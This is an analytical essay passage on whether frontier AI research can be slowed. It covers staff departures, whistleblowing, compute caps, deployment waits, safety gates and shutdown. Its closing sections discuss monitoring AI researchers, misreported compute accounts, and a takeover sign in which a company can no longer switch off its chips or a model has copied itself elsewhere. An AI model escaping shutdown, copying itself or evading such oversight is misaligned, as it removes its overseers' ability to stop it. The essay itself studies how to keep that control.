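Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-3, then the most capable language model. He left in December 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues, including the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They wanted a company that gave safety more weight. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

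The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic wanted more caution, and they brought years of experience in training large models. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. By the spring of 2022, Anthropic had trained the first Claude. Their departure had given OpenAI a strong new rival, and each company now has to worry about the other when it considers slowing down.

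If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have slowed it from inside, or they might have lost every argument. Anthropic also gave its rivals a useful model in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a similar policy three months later. But OpenAI has trained leaders for much of the industry. At least eight of the first 20 signatories shown under *Pacing the Frontier* used to work there and now work for its competitors.

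### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported this, including Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now chief scientist.

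On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI was then developing at a speed of 10, people should aim for 1 or 2. For about three days, the leading AI company had a chief executive who had publicly called for a drastic slowdown.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and said he regretted his part in removing Altman. By late Tuesday Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

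OpenAI's board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay. Microsoft could offer them jobs and chips, and it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. If the board had tried to slow research against its employees' wishes, the research would probably have continued at Microsoft.

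But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dispute for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development. The directors never gave the staff a detailed explanation. So we can't infer from the revolt how employees would treat a chief executive they trusted who showed them evidence of danger. A popular leader who wanted to slow down might benefit from the same loyalty the staff showed Altman.

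The most senior advocates of caution left OpenAI within six months. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control superintelligent AI. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined one competitor, Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another, Safe Superintelligence.

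### The autumn of 2026

Like Leike, Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic more cautious and that he spent three years working on pretraining across the two companies. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

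Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered the risk from current models low. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but, as Axios quotes him, was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger seems to have had similar fears about the technology to Coxon's, but he stayed at Anthropic when Coxon left.

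David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards, after three and a half years there. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On October 3 he explained his decision in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he thought the company had grown by trial and error and was still rushing from launch to launch. He wanted it to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

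David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026). That could be true even if everyone at the company, including its leaders, had good intentions. If each team makes reasonable choices under a launch deadline set by someone else, the company can still move faster than any of the teams would have chosen.

Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers replied publicly on October 8 and OpenAI defended itself the next day.

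OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what information was involved.

According to the researchers, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that when Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

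In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if behaviour that was normal a month earlier can now get people fired, everybody at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Their letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", and Altman and Pachocki have both endorsed the idea.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule and still frighten people who haven't broken it. OpenAI has good reason to guard its secrets, because leaked methods shorten its lead. But stricter secrecy makes it harder for safety staff to ask outsiders for help.

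### Leaving or staying

On the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that insiders have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He also said he had once told himself that the dangers were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved.

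Bengio was recruiting these people for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. It has more than $200 million in new commitments from the Canadian and German governments. So he has an interest in people accepting his argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The main objection is that the people who leave may be the ones who would have supported a slowdown. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 300 of them want it to slow down. If half of the 300 leave, the share who want caution falls from 30 percent to 18, and the next chief executive who proposes a pause will find fewer allies. But if all 300 left in the same week, the company would lose almost a third of its researchers, which might slow it more than they had by arguing from inside. Bengio's advice works better if many people take it together, but since September researchers have mostly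 left one at a time.

Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that the colleagues who stayed behind felt "almost resignation". They assumed the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own part of the work as safe as they could. If this is common, a company full of people who would prefer a slower pace could still go at full speed.

### The scientists who began the Manhattan Project

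Something similar happened to the people who built the first atomic bomb. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Many scientists later joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, left because he no longer had a reason to be there. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

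Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* describes why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the original danger disappeared, but the project sped up. Its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb.

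On June 11, 1945, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report that advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. Five days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

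In July Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it. The US bombed Hiroshima on August 6. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the Franck committee was roughly right about how long the US lead would last.

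The scientists disagreed among themselves, so they had not simply lost to the generals. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the US with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted whatever use would end the war fastest. Only 13 percent opposed using the bomb in the war at all.

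AI researchers today have much more power than Rotblat did. The army controlled the bomb project, wartime secrecy kept its critics quiet, and no rival laboratory could hire them. Coxon could tell 100 million people why he left, and Leike could join a competitor. If a government took over the leading AI project, as Aschenbrenner expected, researchers would be closer to the position of the Chicago scientists, and the intentions of the project's founders would matter less.

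### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also fail to act as one because a single member can take an action that affects everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered people who all mean well but judge the value of an action with some error. If each person acts whenever the action looks good to them, the most optimistic person determines whether it happens, so a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows.

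Suppose an action would do one unit of harm, and each person's error in estimating its value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person will wrongly judge the action to be good 16 percent of the time. In a group of five, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one person will make this mistake.

A secret slowdown is vulnerable to this. An engineer might sincerely believe that it will let a dangerous rival win, and tell investors about it or take the company's newest training method to a competitor. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of breaking the slowdown, the chance that somebody does is

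1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 100 people and a 1 percent chance each, this comes to 63 percent.

| People who could break the slowdown | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The formula assumes that each person decides without regard to the others, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose instead there is a 10 percent chance that something shakes everybody's confidence, such as a rumour that the slowdown is a trick to raise the share price. If that happens, each of the 100 people has a 10 percent chance of breaking the slowdown, and otherwise nobody breaks it. Each person's overall chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that somebody breaks it is now only about 10 percent. When it does break, about ten people break it at once. OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, so a formula that assumes independent decisions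 would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

Differences between people, by contrast, raise the risk. If one person has a 50 percent chance of breaking the slowdown and the other 99 have about 0.5 percent each, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of them breaks it rises to 70 percent. A company worried about secrecy might therefore gain more from noticing one very unhappy researcher than from making everybody slightly more loyal.

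A breach may also do limited damage, because one person who reveals that the leader has slowed down can't continue its research without chips and colleagues. Anthropic announced its training delay, so there was no secret to reveal, but staff who disliked the delay could still take their skills elsewhere.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to the others before acting, or defer to what most of the group would decide. Following this advice would protect a slowdown that most of the staff support. But it would also have kept Rotblat at Los Alamos, and it could silence a whistleblower who sees a danger the majority has missed.

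### Dissent as a brake

The same arithmetic makes it harder for a company to speed up secretly. If 100 people had to know that it had broken an agreed limit, and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 63 percent. Outside evaluators could make reporting easier, because an uneasy employee would have someone in the building to tell.

Employees will report more if they have less to lose by doing so. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of AI Futures Project, refused to sign when he left that spring, although he believed the shares made up most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox made the agreements public in May. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

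The dismissals of 2026 reopened the question. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed. The letter couldn't compel him to do either, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

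Staff can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to announce in June that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards to promise not to build AI for weapons. But the project continued with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

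A refusal that spread across companies could have more effect than one within a single company. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement work for rival companies, and if enough of them declined to train a model they considered unsafe, no competitor could easily hire replacements. So far they have asked the government for help instead. Companies also compete for a small number of people with rare skills, and a reputation for carelessness can make those people harder to hire and keep. Coxon chose Anthropic over OpenAI partly because of its caution, but later left because he thought it wasn't cautious enough.

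Employees have this power only while their company needs them. More than 700 OpenAI employees had it when they threatened to leave in 2023, because the company couldn't have done much research without them. If AI systems did most of the work, a similar walkout might barely slow the research. Fewer people would also need to know about a secret change of pace. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing it, involving ten people instead of 100 would reduce the chance of a leak from 63 percent to 10 percent. The company could then act as one more easily, whether the few people still giving orders wanted to slow down or speed up.

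## Whether AI-driven research can be slowed from inside

Even if the few people still giving orders agree to slow down, they have to make the order take effect in research done mostly by AI systems. How much time they have to do this depends on how quickly AI research speeds itself up.

### How much time the loop leaves

Davidson's example of AI workers writing papers showed when the research loop accelerates. A simple model shows how much time that leaves a manager. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the software's capability doubles the research they do each month.

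For capability to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

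| *r* | First five doublings | Next five | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44 months | 104 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 24 months | 14 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.5 | 20 months | 6 months | 0.75 months |

Suppose managers take three months to notice a problem and stop the research. With *r* at 1.5, capability grows by about half a doubling in that time if the problem appears at the start. If it appears at the tenth doubling, capability doubles at least four more times, so the company ends up with systems at least 16 times as capable as the ones that caused the worry. With *r* at 0.8, capability grows by only a tenth of a doubling during the same delay at the tenth doubling.

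The model can't be right for long when *r* is above 1. At 1.5, capability would become infinite after 29 months. The model leaves out limits on computing power and keeps *r* constant, although good ideas may run out.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that does include computing power, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Software progress is proportional to

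labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI labour doubles while the chips stay the same, research goes only 1.46 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so if *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 8 percent longer instead of 21 percent less time. The loop accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. That threshold may be too high, because better software also makes experiments cheaper, and companies keep buying chips.

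Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of these lines. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) puts it at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their experiments, but a chess program may be a poor guide to language models. A manager can't plan around a range that includes both a rapid explosion and a steady slowdown.

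### What the companies have measured

Nobody has published a measurement of *r* inside a frontier company. Other signs of acceleration exist, though some are weak evidence of how fast it is. Anthropic reported in June that code per engineer had risen eightfold. By the third quarter the rise was more than 45-fold, and in September Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). No measure of the company's progress rose nearly as steeply as its code output.

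In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if those ratings are accurate, they measure who led the work rather than how fast it went. Claude may have taken over the easier projects, or projects that were waiting for chips anyway.

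The best evidence on speed is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining employee surveys, computing and staffing records, and test results for released and unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

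The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

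Tadepalli disputes how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration and concludes that its share was less than half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain when labour and research compute grow together. If Tadepalli is right, a company that wanted to slow down would find it easier, because managers can take chips away from research more easily than they can make AI less useful to researchers.

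Another objection is that the acceleration may have been a one-time jump. In a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress was fairly steady before and after its jump, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

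Anthropic's pace should now level off if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising if AI is driving a loop with *r* above 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of speed fits both explanations, but the next few months of data should help distinguish them.

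In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February, at a rate of about 0.156 a year. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027.

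The record doesn't show how much AI contributed to the fall so far. gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, on far more chips than its earlier models used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from around the time of the change as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have considered it.

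Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in a December 5 note that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, a difference that pretraining loss doesn't capture. So OpenAI may have become much better at one stage of building a model without speeding up the whole process as much.

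### Fewer chips for research

The most direct way to slow research is to give it less compute. AI systems then have fewer chips to run on and fewer experiments to learn from. AI Futures Project's minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. In a later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap of 15 percent and estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

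Growth in a company's total compute limits the delay. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without limits, capability research takes 64 percent of compute. Cutting that to 15 percent removes about three-quarters of the research chips. But if total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a rough calculation puts researchers back to their original number of chips after about 13 months, or about 22 months with a 5 percent share. A fixed percentage therefore mostly causes a single delay, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold research back for longer.

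A constant share also slows research at the wrong time. AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come at fairly low levels of capability, but thinks time is worth more near the end.

A company could weaken the limit by selling an outside firm access to its models and then buying back the training data the firm generates with them, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both. Even honest safety research produces some methods that make models more capable, and the group assumes in its modelling that these are worth another 5 percent of compute. That would double the allowance for capability research and, in the rough calculation above, shorten the delay from 22 months to 16.

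Checking the limit would take a lot of bookkeeping. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, along with the person or AI agent that started it. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

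Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company allowed 5 percent could be using 11 percent.

A company that slows down by moving chips from capability research to customers earns money from them, so it can afford this more easily than an outright pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company should take chips for safety from capability research or from customers. Taking them from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, it still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if the company does most of the extra safety work early. The best plan Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the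 chance by less than one additional percentage point.

That result depends on a limit on how much service customers can lose, since delaying better models hurts them too. It also depends on how much safety researchers learn from each chip, which nobody has measured. But it gives a careful leader an argument for spending more on safety without slowing down, which AI Futures Project's 70 percent floor would not allow.

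### Older models for research

A company can also slow the loop by waiting before it uses its newest models for research. AI Futures Project suggests waiting nine months. Amodei's proposed speed limit would set a shorter wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A government agency could lengthen the wait.

The feedback model helps explain the comparison. Under a waiting rule, research can go only as fast as the best model old enough to use allows, and that model falls further behind the newest one as progress speeds up. The table shows research speed just after a rule takes effect, as a share of full speed, with *r* = 1.5.

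| Wait | Rule begins at the start | Rule begins at the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 70% |
| 60 days | 82% | 27% |
| 9 months | 45% | 2% |

A wait therefore slows research more as research speeds up, unlike a fixed share of compute. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) similarly conclude that a compute cap slows progress at once, while a wait helps more in the long run, so they would ideally use both.

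But the waits that Anthropic has adopted or proposed are short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated their effects the day after Amodei's essay appeared, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The table gives the median delays.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
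| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, which a 14-day wait delayed by 37 days. They also used AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. Häggström had allowed for a total delay of 12 weeks from Anthropic's waits, but only by assuming that research stops completely during each one. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower because they assume research continues with the previous AI model.

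None of these estimates comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide. An agency could gain that much time by making the wait much longer, but companies would then be far more tempted to break the rule. At the tenth doubling in the feedback model, a company that ignored a nine-month wait would do research about 40 times as fast as one that had just begun to follow it.

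A company could also exploit the wording of the speed limit by training many models, each only slightly better than the last, and arguing that none has significantly greater capabilities. Exceptions for safety research, like the one in Anthropic's 14-day rule, require somebody to decide which work qualifies. AI Futures Project would drop such exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

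Selling the new model during the wait could backfire for a leader acting alone. AI Futures Project likes the idea of the public getting models before their developers can use them for research, because it gives society time to respond. But rivals that didn't follow the same rule could then use the leader's newest model in their research while the leader worked with an older one. The leader can avoid this by delaying the release as well, but it would lose sales.

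### Gates that depend on safety

A gate holds a model back until the company can show that its safeguards are good enough. According to the Associated Press, Amodei wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security keep pace. A gate on internal use keeps the company from using the model in its own research, whereas a gate on public release does little to slow that research. Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

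In principle, a gate fits the problem better than a cap or a wait, because it delays research for as long as the safety problem lasts. In the summer, AI Futures Project called limits of this kind, based on assessed risk, its best guess at the ideal system. By November, Lifland preferred caps on compute for now, because he thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

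Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" illustrates how hard it can be to judge whether AI research has sped up by a given amount. The company considers the threshold met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up exactly matches that rate, but its range extends well above and below it. In early November, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the same evidence and thought the company had already met it. Later that month, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

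Anthropic may have missed an earlier threshold too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A simpler measure might cause fewer disputes. Pachocki proposes that companies set common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a precise number and has tracked progress well for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI put itself at a real disadvantage by publishing its own figures, which Pachocki acknowledged gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood.

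But a limit on loss would miss everything that happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If this is Epoch AI's index, the 22-point difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but warns that limiting it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

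Testing also takes time. METR's team needed 11 weeks for an assessment at Anthropic, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. With *r* at 1.5, a company at the tenth doubling would pass through at least three more in 11 weeks, so the assessors would be describing systems it had already replaced. The company can prevent this by stopping research until the assessors finish, but each test would then delay it by 11 weeks, during which a rival could make several doublings.

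### What builds up behind a brake

A company that slows its AI research can build up an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that later helps it make up much of the lost time. For example, Lifland uses a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company continues its other research and can start the run with better methods. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low, but even so, the company would make up more than 90 percent of the delay.

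The six-week delay may still matter for safety. Amodei says it helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But if Lifland is roughly right, keeping the 14-day wait in place throughout takeoff would slow the company more than the six-week delay did.

OpenAI may have built up a larger overhang in pretraining without planning to. If gw's account is correct, its researchers kept finding improvements during the company's two lost years of scaling, and the gains arrived together in 2026. A deliberate pause in pretraining could end the same way. Kaplan worries about the same problem, that companies would use the time under a loss limit to find better training methods.

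Taking chips away from all capability research prevents more of this, because researchers then have fewer experiments to learn from. But staff can still think of ideas and find ways to run existing models with less compute.

A company under the 5 percent rule also keeps its chips. If it went straight back to 64 percent, it would have almost 13 times as much compute for capability research. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra experiments alone would make research about three times as fast, and the extra AI workers would speed it up further. A careful company would raise the share in small steps, but if it lifts the limit because a rival is about to overtake it, it will want all the chips back at once.

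### Managers who need AI to follow the research

All these brakes require somebody to know what the research systems are doing. Suppose managers can read a tenth of the reports that their AI researchers write. If the number of reports doubles with each doubling of capability and people read no faster, managers will read only about 0.3 percent of them after five doublings. They would need AI systems to select from the rest and summarise the selection for them.

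Dean and Larsen's bookkeeping would also partly depend on AI, since AI systems would help decide which jobs count as capability research. They list several ways the published figures could be misleading, including deception by executives and "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about". A company might also misclassify work without anyone meaning to deceive, because staff under pressure to meet a target tend to judge doubtful cases in their own favour. An honest chief executive could therefore sign a false report. Dean and Larsen reply that a public commitment would give executives and boards a strong reason to check.

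Sampling makes the checking easier. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were only 1 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent. These odds stay the same however much research the company does, so people could keep up with the number of cases. They would still need to understand the projects well enough to recognise a false label, which gets harder as the research gets more advanced.

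Monitoring of AI systems is imperfect, and even with honest staff and extensive access, people may not be able to agree on how fast the research is moving. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other unpublished data, yet both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. At the time, people still mostly led Anthropic's research.

### Switching off the chips

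People can stop AI research without understanding it. AI systems run on chips in data centres that people own, and a company can end a training run, revoke its models' access or cut the power. If the chips stop running, the research stops too, however large *r* is. In September, OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most advanced models without first working out exactly how much they contributed to its research.

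A full stop is also easier to check than a chosen speed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research, including a rule about older models, requires a verified account of how a company uses its compute, because the company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He makes an exception for measures as extreme as shutting off the chips.

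But the same chips also serve customers. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter was about $185 million a day, so turning everything off would soon become very expensive. A company can instead stop all internal use and keep serving customers, which is the simplest form of pause that AI Futures Project describes. The company would only have to distinguish outside customers from its own staff, not safety research from capability research. But it couldn't use its best models for safety work during the pause.

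The company also has to remain able to switch off its chips. AI Futures Project says one possible early sign of an AI takeover is that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre. Even if the company shut down its own chips, a model could keep running elsewhere if it had copied itself or if someone had stolen its weights.

As long as the switch works, the main difficulty is deciding when to use it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, but people who disagree about what the evidence means may take months to reach that conclusion. A company could shorten the delay by making research stop every two weeks unless managers approved more. With *r* at 1.5, capability at the tenth doubling would still grow by more than half a doubling between approvals. To prolong a pause, managers would have to keep refusing approval while rivals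 caught up.
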